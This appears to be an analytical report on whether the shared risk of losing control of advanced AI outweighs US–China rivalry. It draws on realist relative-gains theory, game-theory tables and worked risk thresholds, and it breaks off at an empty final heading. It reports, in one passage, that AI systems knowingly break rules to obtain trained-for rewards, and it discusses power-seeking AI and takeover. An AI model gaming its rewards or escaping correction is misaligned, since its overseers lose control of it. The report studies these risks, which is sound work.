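# Whether the shared risk of losing control of AI outweighs competition between states

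## Relative gains, mutual vulnerability and loss of control

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, partly for its economic and military uses. Some researchers argue that this competition endangers both countries, because a sufficiently advanced AI system might escape its builder's control and harm everyone, including the builder's rivals. On this view, the two governments have a stronger interest in avoiding that outcome than in beating each other, so they should hold back together. The usual precedent is the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, when each superpower could destroy the other even if the other struck first. Strategists call this condition mutual vulnerability, and many of them credit it with keeping the two from war.

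The argument that the shared risk of losing control of AI outweighs competition between states conflicts with realism, a school of thought in international relations. Realists expect rivalry to outlast most common interests because they think states judge their gains relative to those of their rivals.

### Why states ask who gains more

Realists start from anarchy, by which they mean only that no authority stands above states to enforce promises or protect the weak. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave the school its modern form, also assumed that states want above all to survive. As John Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz deduced from these two premises that states will care a great deal about their place in the balance of power. They will try to stay somewhat stronger than their likely rivals, because that improves their odds of survival.

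Cooperation can be risky even when both states gain from it. If a bargain makes two states richer but splits the gains two to one, the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other. Waltz therefore argued that an insecure state must ask "Who will gain more?" and not only whether both will gain. The problem can arise even if neither state is hostile, because each is unsure what the other will want later.

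Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this reasoning against the liberal institutionalists, who held that international institutions could help self-interested states cooperate. In their models, states count absolute gains, meaning what each gets for itself. Grieco replied that states also count relative gains, meaning what each gets compared with a rival. He argued that all states fear others will move ahead, though only some want to come out on top, so he called them "defensive positionalists".

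### Grieco's formula

Grieco put the idea into a short equation:

*U = V − k(W − V)*

*V* is the state's own payoff from a deal, *W* is its partner's, and *U* (utility) is the deal's value to the state given both payoffs. The coefficient *k* is the state's sensitivity to relative gains, or the weight it puts on the gap between the two payoffs. If *k* were zero, *U* would equal *V* and only absolute gains would count. Grieco held that *k* is always above zero, even between allies, so the gap lowers the deal's value to the state when the partner gets more and raises it when the state does.

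In an example using numbers from Lieshout (1992), *Neo-institutional realism*, a deal brings one state 25 units and its partner 60, a gap of 35. If *k*, the weight the first state gives to that gap, is 0.7, it values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 and barely accepts. If *k* is 0.8, the value falls to 25 − 28 = −3, and the state rejects a deal that would have made it 25 units better off. The state switches from accepting to rejecting when *k* passes *V*/(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own gain and *W* its partner's. Here that is 25/35, or about 0.71.

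If the partner has the same *k* of 0.8, it values the deal at 60 + 28 = 88, which leaves plenty of room for compensation. Handing over 10 units would change the shares to 35 and 50 and raise the reluctant state's valuation to 35 − 0.8 × 15 = 23. Governments do make such payments, and Grieco mentions the subsidies that drew Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System. So a state that worries about relative gains may be bargaining over the terms of a deal rather than rejecting it outright.

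Lieshout meant his example as a criticism. Grieco had written that a state will stay out of an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain relatively more, yet under his formula, with *k* at 0.7, a state could accept a deal in which its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout's other objection, which matters more for AI, is that the formula measures gains from zero, as if a state that refuses a deal stays where it was. But refusal can be dangerous, and a state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it.

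A shared danger matters even in realist reasoning. If a disaster would harm both states equally, the gap *W* − *V* is zero, and no value of *k*, however large, makes the disaster more acceptable. The states may still not cooperate to prevent it, because prevention may burden one more than the other or give one of them a lead.

### When relative gains matter less

Two papers from 1991 set the classic limits on the realist claim. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) traced states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. A gap is worrying when the state that is ahead could benefit from using force to exploit it. Where an attacker would lose more from war than it could win, a state can let its partner gain more and take its own absolute gains. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*,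 Snidal (1991) found that relative gains do impede cooperation between two states, but much less so when there are more competitors. Two states that make a deal both gain relative to everyone outside it, which offsets some of what either loses to the other.

Snidal's result is only somewhat reassuring in the case of AI. Mosher (2003) contends in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that analyses of this kind rest on two inaccurate assumptions. According to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods, which are benefits that nobody can keep from outsiders. Avoiding a global AI catastrophe would be a public good. States that had given up nothing would be just as safe as those that had held back, so the states in the agreement would gain no advantage over anyone.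 The race may also be close to a two-player contest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model it with two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* because so few have the computing infrastructure and the talent.

Powell's condition bears more directly on the nuclear precedent. Mutual vulnerability is about as strong a case as there could be of force doing its user more harm than good, so nuclear rivals ought to worry less about each other's gains. How far they did is a historical question. In a later essay, Waltz held that nuclear weapons had decisively changed how some states provide for their security but had left anarchy in place.

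### What the AI argument assumes

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition, and their own covers only economically important tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard. Most definitions in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) require a system that at least matches people across a general range of useful tasks, with some autonomy.

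Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train these systems rather than programming their behaviour rule by rule, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) identifies two ways alignment can fail. Developers may specify the wrong goals, or they may specify the right ones but the system learns something else.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in a way that nobody can correct or stop. If engineers can switch off and retrain a badly aligned system, it is only a faulty product. Katzke and Futerman fear that a sufficiently intelligent system might not stay correctable, because power is useful for reaching a wide range of goals, including harmless-looking ones. Roussel and colleagues treat the resulting damage as a shared harm that threatens both the developer and its rival.

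The case for racing rests on the possibility of a decisive advantage, a lead in capability large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for such an advantage. The leap in capability must come too fast for other states to match, since rivals could keep pace with gradual gains or step in to stop them. The AI must also undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

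That second condition is demanding, and the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could meet it. A disarming first strike would have to work without any real-world test, against a defender that could use decoys, randomise its movements and disconnect its systems from outside networks. He thinks a perfect defence against nuclear attack would be no easier to achieve.

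If Fearon is wrong, AI gives states reasons for both restraint and competition. Losing control of it would be a disaster for all of them. But a decisive advantage in AI would make it worthwhile again for nuclear powers to use force against each other, and by Powell's reasoning that is when a rival's gains are most worrying.

### Two games

Whether rivalry or shared risk prevails depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. In the two game theory tables below, each state either races, developing advanced AI as fast as it can, or holds back to a pace judged safe. The numbers are ranks, from 4 for a state's best outcome to 1 for its worst, with the row state's rank first. They show only order, so a 4 is not twice as good as a 2. The orderings follow Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985).

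In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in a serious crime and have the evidence to convict them only of a minor one. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, and both end up with heavier sentences than if they had kept quiet. Applied to AI:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

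Racing gets a state its best outcome instead of its second best if its rival holds back, and spares it the worst if its rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race, although both would have preferred that neither did. Reassurance doesn't help in a single round, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

The stag hunt is named after a group of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep their places. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a small meal but lets the stag escape.

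| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **State races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the top two ranks have changed places, but each state now does best to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Either outcome can last once both sides expect it, so mutual restraint depends on trust. Katzke and Futerman call this game a trust dilemma. They think it describes the race to superintelligence, and they look to verification to resolve it.

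Both games assume that each side prefers joint restraint to a joint race. Oye calls a case where at least one side doesn't "Deadlock", and that side has nothing to gain from an agreement. He repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that analysts who see conflict should consider Deadlock before asking why the sides failed to act on a common interest.

That warning applies to some models of AI competition. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". This closely resembles Grieco's formula, which rearranges to (1 + *k*)*V* − *kW*. But the paper leaves the danger of misalignment out of the security function because it treats strategic defeat as an immediate threat and misalignment as a prospective one. Pausing therefore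 lowers a state's score by construction. With a coefficient below one, two equally matched states score higher when both race than when both hold back, which makes the game Deadlock. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when the danger of misalignment is counted outside the security function.

Roussel and colleagues find that the contest can be a race, a trust problem or a case for mutual restraint, depending above all on how bad states consider loss of control to be. Sensitivity to relative gains makes racing more attractive. If a state cares enough about its lead over rivals, racing while they hold back can become its favourite outcome, which turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

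### What "override" could mean

People who say that the shared danger overrides competition may have different outcomes in mind. The danger might end the competition, with governments no longer seeking a lead in advanced AI because relative position had ceased to matter to them compared with survival. Or it might limit the competition, so that rivals still compete over chips, commercial AI and conventional weapons but accept a limit such as a ban on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman propose this kind of limit, and note that the United States could pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Or the race might continue, with rivals cooperating only on something small, such as warning each other of accidents.

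These outcomes demand very different things of a state that cares about relative gains. For competition to end, the danger would have to completely outweigh the state's concern about the gap with its rival. A limit requires both sides to value it more than the lead they might have won without it. Narrow cooperation is possible even when *k* is high, provided the arrangement gives neither side an advantage. Which of these outcomes, if any, can the danger of losing control of AI bring about?

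## The argument that a common danger should end the race

The boldest claim about the shared danger is that it should stop the race to superintelligence altogether. The claim depends on six premises:

1. Advanced AI may escape its developers' control.
2. If one state loses control of such a system, every state is in danger.
3. Racing makes loss of control more likely.
4. Governments recognise all this.
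5. Each government knows that its rivals recognise it too.
6. Governments care more about surviving than about their position relative to rivals.
7. Conclusion: rivals should prefer joint restraint to racing.

Few authors spell out every step. Katzke and Futerman, for example, do not argue for premises 4 and 5, which follow from their assumption that governments are rational and well informed.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both states prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but they race anyway. The danger would stop them only if it made joint restraint better for each state than racing alone while its rival holds back. A state racing alone could still lose control of its AI, which makes that option less attractive. But with no rival close behind, it could go slowly and test carefully, and it would win the whole prize if things went well.

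### The same conclusion from the atomic bomb

Some realists drew a similar conclusion from nuclear weapons. John Herz, a political scientist, coined the term "security dilemma" for the way one state's defensive arming frightens others into arming. In *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959), he argued that the bomb had broken the hard shell that had let a state protect its people. Since no state could make itself safe alone, he thought each had to treat the survival of mankind as part of its own interest. Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) described international politics as a struggle for power, had come to believe by the 1960s that the nation-state could no longer protect anyone and that nuclear weapons belonged under supranational control. Daniel Deudney was more moderate in *Bounding Power* (2007). He agreed that states could no longer be secure under anarchy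 in a nuclear world, but thought they could bind one another through arms control without a world government.

In 2023, Nathan Sears turned this into a challenge to realism. No nation can outlive humanity, so a threat to humanity threatens every nation. Sears asked why states don't remove such threats if they put survival first, as realists say.

Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may consider another threat to its survival more likely than loss of control. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States abstains, and it regards Chinese domination as at least as bad as loss of control. Racing then carries half the risk of disaster that abstaining does, so a government that cares only about survival will race.

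Premise 6 is therefore weaker than it looks. Where a decisive advantage is possible, a state's survival depends on its relative position, so putting survival first doesn't settle what the state should do. In this example, an agreement would change the answer only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

The example also depends on treating domination and extinction as equally bad, which people have disputed since the Manhattan Project. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the project, considered the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, and said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials who share that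 view might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

### Common aversions

In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), Arthur Stein, another political scientist, distinguished two reasons for states to make decisions jointly, one of which is a shared fear. In a dilemma of common interests, such as the prisoner's dilemma, both sides want a particular outcome but can't reach it by acting independently. In a dilemma of common aversions, both sides want to avoid a particular outcome but disagree about which alternative is best. For example, two drivers who arrive at a crossroads together both want to avoid a crash, but neither wants to wait.

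The remedies also differ. Drivers mostly follow a rule about who goes first because ignoring it risks a crash, but an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma needs monitoring, since each side can gain immediately by cheating. *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein, 1990) gives arms control treaties as an example of such an agreement.

Loss of control seems to be a common aversion, which would weaken the argument. In the game of chicken, two drivers avoid a crash if either gives way, but each hopes the other will. In the AI version, a joint race is the worst outcome for both states, but each would most like to race while the other holds back. Stein points out that actors in such situations often try to move first and leave the other to yield. Two governments could agree that a joint race would be a disaster and still compete over which of them should stop.

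In the stag hunt, which Stein calls the assurance game, both sides most prefer joint restraint. He thought states in this position would need no formal arrangement as long as each knew what the other preferred. Premise 5 therefore matters a great deal.

Stein's book also has a precise version of premise 6. A state with "lexicographic" preferences that put survival first considers other goals only when choosing between options that do equally well on survival. Such a state would refuse any added risk to its survival, however large the prize. But Stein argued that states facing certain loss tend to gamble. In 1941, Japan's leaders faced an American oil embargo and pressure to give up their conquests in Asia. They attacked Pearl Harbor although they recognised that the United States would win a long war if it fully mobilised. A government that believed it was about to lose an AI race might take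 similar chances with safety.

### Turning the case for racing against itself

Katzke and Futerman published their paper in December 2024, a month after a commission reporting to the US Congress had recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that states are rational and want above all to survive. They then try to show that anyone who believes this should not want to race.

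Their main point about control is that if an AI were powerful enough to give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be as bad as possible. A system able to defeat the armed forces of every great power could, if nobody controlled it, also defeat those of the state that built it. Advocates of racing therefore can't consistently claim that the AI would be unbeatable in American hands and that losing control of it would be manageable.

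Proponents also argue that a decisive advantage would make loss of control more likely. An AI system would have to outclass rival AI systems as well as rival armies to provide such an advantage. That suggests AI would have improved very rapidly, perhaps because it had taken over much of AI research. Methods that controlled one generation might fail on the next, and developers would have little time to find new ones. A race would shorten that time further and draw effort away from research on control.

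This second argument is only comparative. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so an advocate could accept that rapid progress multiplies the risk by ten and still think it rises only from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. The critique shows that loss of control would be fatal, but not that it is likely enough to outweigh the prize.

Their case against racing also rests on two dangers besides loss of control. They expect a state to consider attacking a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. They also think that the few people in command of a superintelligence would have as overwhelming a power over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy. In their view, a non-negligible chance of any one of these three dangers is enough for both states to prefer that neither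 builds superintelligence, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

They illustrate that dilemma with a table in which joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and holding back alone 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better once *p* passes 1/9, or about 11%. This is why they claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the threshold is this low because joint restraint is assigned a value of 10. If that value were 3, still the highest in the table, *p* would have to pass one half.

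### Does the danger change the game?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the most detailed defence of premise 3. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, developers will replace each generation of AI in half the time, and researchers will have half as long to study it or use it for safety work. By the time AI reaches any given level of capability, they will have learned less about keeping it safe. Much safety research also consists of testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and a worrying result is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

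Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a serious objection to their own argument. Researchers may need more capable AI to make progress on alignment, both as something to study and as a source of labour. If so, slowing AI down would slow alignment research too. They answer that a race would push AI labour, like human labour, towards making systems more capable. They add that many of the risks are partly social. Of the five catastrophic risks they list, solving alignment would by itself remove only a takeover by misaligned AI. It would leave deliberate misuse, preventive war, a build-up of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users intend. Addressing these risks takes legislation and treaties, which need time and which faster AI progress can't easily speed up.

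They then show how their arguments change the choice between racing and restraint. The table below gives one state's payoffs as they add each argument. The game is symmetrical, so the rival's payoffs follow the same pattern, and they say that only the order of the numbers matters.

| What the payoffs take into account | Both hold back | State races alone | State holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
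| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Plus the catastrophic risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Plus doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Plus the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the catastrophic risks lowers the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1, but the order of the outcomes stays the same, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Each state still does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both now have more to lose from a joint race.

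Doubts about whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage then lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is better whatever the rival does. But a state still loses nothing by racing, since it does equally well if its rival holds back and better if its rival races.

Only the last row is a stag hunt. Its payoff for joint restraint rises to 5 because the two authors expect cooperation to reduce the risks of AI, and perhaps the risk of war. They may be right, but a government that doubts it can get a working agreement has no reason to expect that payoff.

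The danger would matter more if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum counted it differently in their tables. They apply the catastrophic risks only to a joint race, although a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI. They also rank holding back while a rival races below a joint race, which treats domination by the rival as worse than a race with all its risks. In a footnote they allow that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, but they set the point aside.

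If a government agreed with that footnote and moved a joint race to the bottom of the second row, changing nothing else, the game would become chicken. If it also decided that racing alone was worse than joint restraint, holding back would be its best choice whatever its rival did, and it would need no assurances. So the danger can turn the race into almost any game, depending on how a government compares extinction with domination and how risky it thinks racing alone is.

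Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race too. They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that was certain to do so.

### Three risks of a race

Matthew Rendall joined the same two authors for the October 2026 paper, written for scholars of international relations. They distinguish three risks: a rival may overtake the state that started the race, the race may set off a war, and AI may escape human control. Earlier arms races also carried the first two risks, but the third is new, and Rendall and colleagues think it changes what winning means. A state with a decisive advantage might replace anarchy among states with a hierarchy and put itself at the top, but if its AI escaped, the AI could end up at the top instead.

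The risk of being overtaken is a good reason not to start a race, but once one has begun, the same risk becomes a reason to go faster, which makes the other two risks worse.

On premise 1, Rendall and colleagues cite AI systems that already knowingly break rules to get the rewards they learned to seek in training. These systems are still far from unstoppable. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the argument for expecting AI to seek power, whatever its goals, closely resembles the neorealist argument that states seek power under anarchy, whatever their intentions. Realists should at least find the argument familiar. Rendall and colleagues don't think conflict between AI and humans is inevitable, but they consider the possible harm too great to ignore.

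Their most practical point, which comes from premise 2, is that each state has a reason to share what it learns about alignment, even without an agreement, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Concern about relative gains could still discourage sharing, since a technique that makes a rival's AI more reliable may also make it more useful, including to the rival's armed forces.

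### Wanting only a general lead

Katzke and Futerman partly acknowledge a gap in the internal critique. They say the dominant view in US politics at the time was only that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China.

Someone who expects AI to bring steady gains and no decisive advantage can reject the critique's starting point. On that view, it doesn't follow that an uncontrolled system could defeat every army on earth, and slower progress would give developers more time to correct mistakes. An uncontrolled AI might still do enormous damage, but that needs a separate argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise don't direct their argument at people who hold this view. In their view, a race needs a finishing line, which is why there is no GDP race, and falling behind is much less frightening if a state can catch up later.

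Pursuing a general lead in AI can still be dangerous. A country that wants the best AI for business, science and defence has reason to keep building more capable general-purpose systems, and it could build a dangerous one without deciding to race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI work. The harder the two are to tell apart, the harder it is for countries to give up the race to superintelligence while still competing for a general lead. Katzke and Futerman themselves think a treaty covering AI in general would be unlikely to succeed, because AI's civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish.

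In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) defend a version of this argument that is acceptable to someone who wants a general lead. They assume that the United States will compete to stay ahead, and they consider it obvious that both it and China want the human race to survive. They think the two countries' interests diverge over AI outcomes between the extremes of good and bad, especially over relative gains and the distribution of power. They therefore recommend competing and cooperating at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they sought nuclear advantages over each other, sold reactors to developing countries and signed arms control agreements.

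Their case depends much less on a decisive advantage. They expect China to acquire very powerful AI whatever the United States does, because China has the engineers and export controls on chips only delay it. If neither country can keep the other from having such systems, each has to care how safely the other builds them. They also urge Washington to reassure Beijing that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule, since a government that feared for its survival might cut corners on safety or even go to war.

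This realism leads to a weaker conclusion. Brundage and Werner admit that safety and competition are deeply intertwined, so governments can't simply share everything related to one and compete over everything related to the other. Their argument supports limiting the competition and taking joint precautions against disaster, but it gives neither government a reason to stop caring who is ahead.

### Which premises the objections attack

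People who expect AI to remain controllable reject premise 1, and experts disagree about it so widely that governments find it hard to act on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, disputes premise 3, arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Premise 4 is doubtful if governments worry less about accidents with their own technology than about a rival's intentions. Premise 5 can fail even if every government is privately alarmed, because each may be unsure whether the others are. Climate policy gives reason to doubt premise 6, since governments that accepted a shared danger still worried about their competitiveness.

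Other critics could accept all six premises and still reject the conclusion. The danger might be real but too small to outweigh the advantage the winner would keep if no catastrophe occurred. And because the danger comes from a state's own AI, a government may think it can protect itself by being careful, without having to trust its rival.

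## How large the danger must be before restraint pays

A government may accept that losing control of AI would be a catastrophe and still think the chance of it too small to justify giving up the race. How likely the catastrophe must be before the government chooses restraint depends on how much worse it would be than losing the race, how much the government cares about its position relative to its rival, and whether that rival is already racing.

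### A worked example

This example is original to this report, and its numbers are arbitrary. Two states each choose between racing and holding back. The winner of a race gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. A catastrophe gives both −9, so the drop from losing to catastrophe is nine times the drop from winning to losing.

If only one state races, a catastrophe happens with probability *p*₁, and if it doesn't, that state wins. If both race, a catastrophe happens with probability *p*₂, and if it doesn't, each state is equally likely to win.

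Grieco's formula, *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), adjusts these payoffs for concern about the gap between the two states. The winner is 1 ahead and so values victory at 1 + *k*, while the loser is 1 behind and values defeat at −*k*. In a catastrophe both states lose the same amount, so the gap is zero and the payoff stays at −9 whatever *k* is.

Suppose the rival holds back. A state that also holds back gets 0.5. If it races, it can expect

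(1 − *p*₁)(1 + *k*) − 9*p*₁

Holding back is better if this is less than 0.5, which is the case once *p*₁ passes the threshold

(0.5 + *k*)/(10 + *k*)

The numerator is how much more the state values victory than joint restraint, and the denominator is how much more it values victory than catastrophe. The last column of the table shows how the threshold falls if catastrophe is worth −99 instead of −9.

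| Sensitivity to relative gains (*k*) | Value of defeat | Threshold, catastrophe at −9 | Threshold, catastrophe at −99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | −1 | 13.6% | 1.5% |
| 5 | −5 | 36.7% | 5.2% |
| 9 | −9 | 50% | 8.7% |

A state that cares only about absolute gains gives up the race once the risk passes one in twenty. A state with a *k* of 5 would race alone even if it had a one-in-three chance of destroying itself and everyone else.

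### One level of risk, two games

Suppose a lone racer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and two racers together have a 12% chance. If neither state cares about relative gains, a lone racer can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and the other payoffs follow in the same way:

| *k* = 0 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.9, 0 |
| **State races** | 0, −0.9 | −0.64, −0.64 |

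This is a stag hunt, because 0.5 is better than 0 if the rival holds back and −0.64 is better than −0.9 if it races. With the same risks but a *k* of 1, the lone racer's payoff rises to 0.9:

| *k* = 1 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.8, 0.9 |
| **State races** | 0.9, −1.8 | −0.64, −0.64 |

Now racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes at a *k* of about 0.56. A joint race has the same value in both tables because each state is as likely to finish ahead as behind, so the relative terms cancel.

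In material terms, each state would be better off losing to a rival that was certain to stay in control (worth 0) than racing (worth −0.64). *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar trap among firms. Once the market in its model is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

Grieco's formula gives a lead the same weight as a deficit of equal size, which fits badly with his description of states as "defensive positionalists". Suppose a state subtracts *k* for defeat but adds nothing for victory. Racing alone is then worth (1 − *p*₁) − 9*p*₁, and the threshold stays at 5% however large *k* is. With risks of 10% and 12%, the game remains a stag hunt at every value of *k*. Such a state races only because it thinks its rival might, so reassurance could restrain it, though it wouldn't restrain a state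 that wanted the lead for its own sake.

### When the rival is already racing

If a rival is already racing, a state that holds back avoids only the risk that its own entry would add. With *k* at 0 and *p*₁ at 10%, holding back is worth −0.9 and racing is worth 0.5 − 9.5*p*₂. Racing is therefore the better choice only if *p*₂ is below about 14.7%, so the state does better to stay out if its entry would add more than about 4.7 percentage points of risk.

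The size of the original danger matters surprisingly little. If the rival racing alone carried a 50% risk (*p*₁), joining the race would still be worthwhile as long as the combined risk (*p*₂) stayed below 52.6%. Concern about relative gains makes a state more willing to join. With that concern set at *k* = 1 and *p*₁ back at 10%, joining is worthwhile until *p*₂ reaches 24.2%.

If entering the race added a great deal of risk, states might hold back without a treaty. With *k* at 0, *p*₁ at 10% and *p*₂ at 20%, each state does better by holding back, regardless of what the other does.

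If entering the race added no risk, the danger of catastrophe would not affect a state's decision, because the state would face the same danger whether it raced or not. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect". In Tan's model, the race to AGI is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and each side has to decide when to deploy. A larger catastrophe doesn't make either side wait and only widens the "suicide region", Tan's term for the range of conditions in which both sides deploy even though they expect a net loss.

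Tan's result depends on treating the rival's acceleration as given. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let each side respond to the other. Two firms continually adjust how fast they develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only once the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, and it can grow as the gap widens. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which neither firm could do better by changing course alone. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, and when the danger is high, only pacing can.

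In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses leaves its rival in front. The rival's speed then determines the danger to both firms, which gives the rival a selfish reason to slow down. The firms in the model maximise profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

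### When defeat is as bad as extinction

The attitude behind "Better dead than Red" corresponds to a *k* of 9 in the worked example, where defeat and catastrophe are both worth −9. If the rival holds back, the threshold is 50%, and it would stay there if catastrophe were worth −99 or −999, provided defeat were equally bad. This is because racing alone is then a gamble between victory and an outcome as bad as defeat, and the value of joint restraint is halfway between the two.

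Such a state could therefore accept joint restraint if it thought a race more likely than not to end in catastrophe. But if its rival raced, it would race too unless catastrophe was certain, because holding back would guarantee it a payoff of −9. If *k* is above 9, the state would rather see everyone destroyed than lose, and the threshold rises towards 100%.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) measure how bad it is for a team developing AI to lose to a rival with a variable called enmity, *e*. The team's own success is worth 1 to it, disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − *e*. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1. The model excludes higher values, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success.

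On this scale, enmity in the worked example is 0.1 when *k* is 0, about 0.27 when *k* is 1, and 1 when *k* is 9. The threshold for holding back against a restrained rival is always half the enmity.

### How much risk a racer will take

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team races to develop AI and chooses only how careful to be. A team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, *μ*. The team's safety level runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete safety. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds its AI first. The AI then succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

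If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), where *μ* is the maximum capability, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. If that figure is above 1, each chooses complete safety. At this level, the added risk from cutting safety further would exactly offset the benefit of a better chance of winning. With two teams and a maximum capability of 0.5, both are completely safe if enmity is 0.25 or lower. The chance of disaster is 50% at an enmity of 0.5 and 75% at an enmity of 1. With five teams and an enmity of 1, it rises to 90%.

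Restraint here declines gradually as enmity rises past a certain point. What teams know about each other's capabilities also affects how much risk they take. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies this effect in races between states.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, add the option of waiting. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely and win. Victory is worth 0, disaster −1 and defeat −*e*. The paper restricts *e* to values below 1, so defeat is less bad than disaster, on the grounds that rival leaders might both prefer a world run by the other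 to the annihilation of both countries.

Under certain conditions, both states wait until the technology is safe if the risk of disaster from cautiously deploying a basic version is at least half of enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying it ends the race. If that chance were 50% and the risk of disaster were 1%, enmity could be no higher than 0.04 for both states to wait. The worked example applies the same rule to the special case where a state that races alone always ends the race.

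Above that level of hostility, the danger depends partly on which state is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* explains that a bitter rival only slightly behind may gamble on unsafe AI, so the shared risk can fall if that rival catches up. When hostility is moderate or the rival is weak, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

A partial improvement in a technology's safety can also raise the overall chance of disaster by removing the reason for restraint. In one of Stafford and colleagues' calculations, with an enmity of 0.3, both states can refrain from deploying their most powerful versions if each such deployment carries a risk of more than about 20%, but they always deploy them if the risk is below about 17%. In the worked example, with a *k* of 1, reducing a lone racer's risk from 14% to 13% likewise makes joint restraint unstable.

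### Whether to race at all

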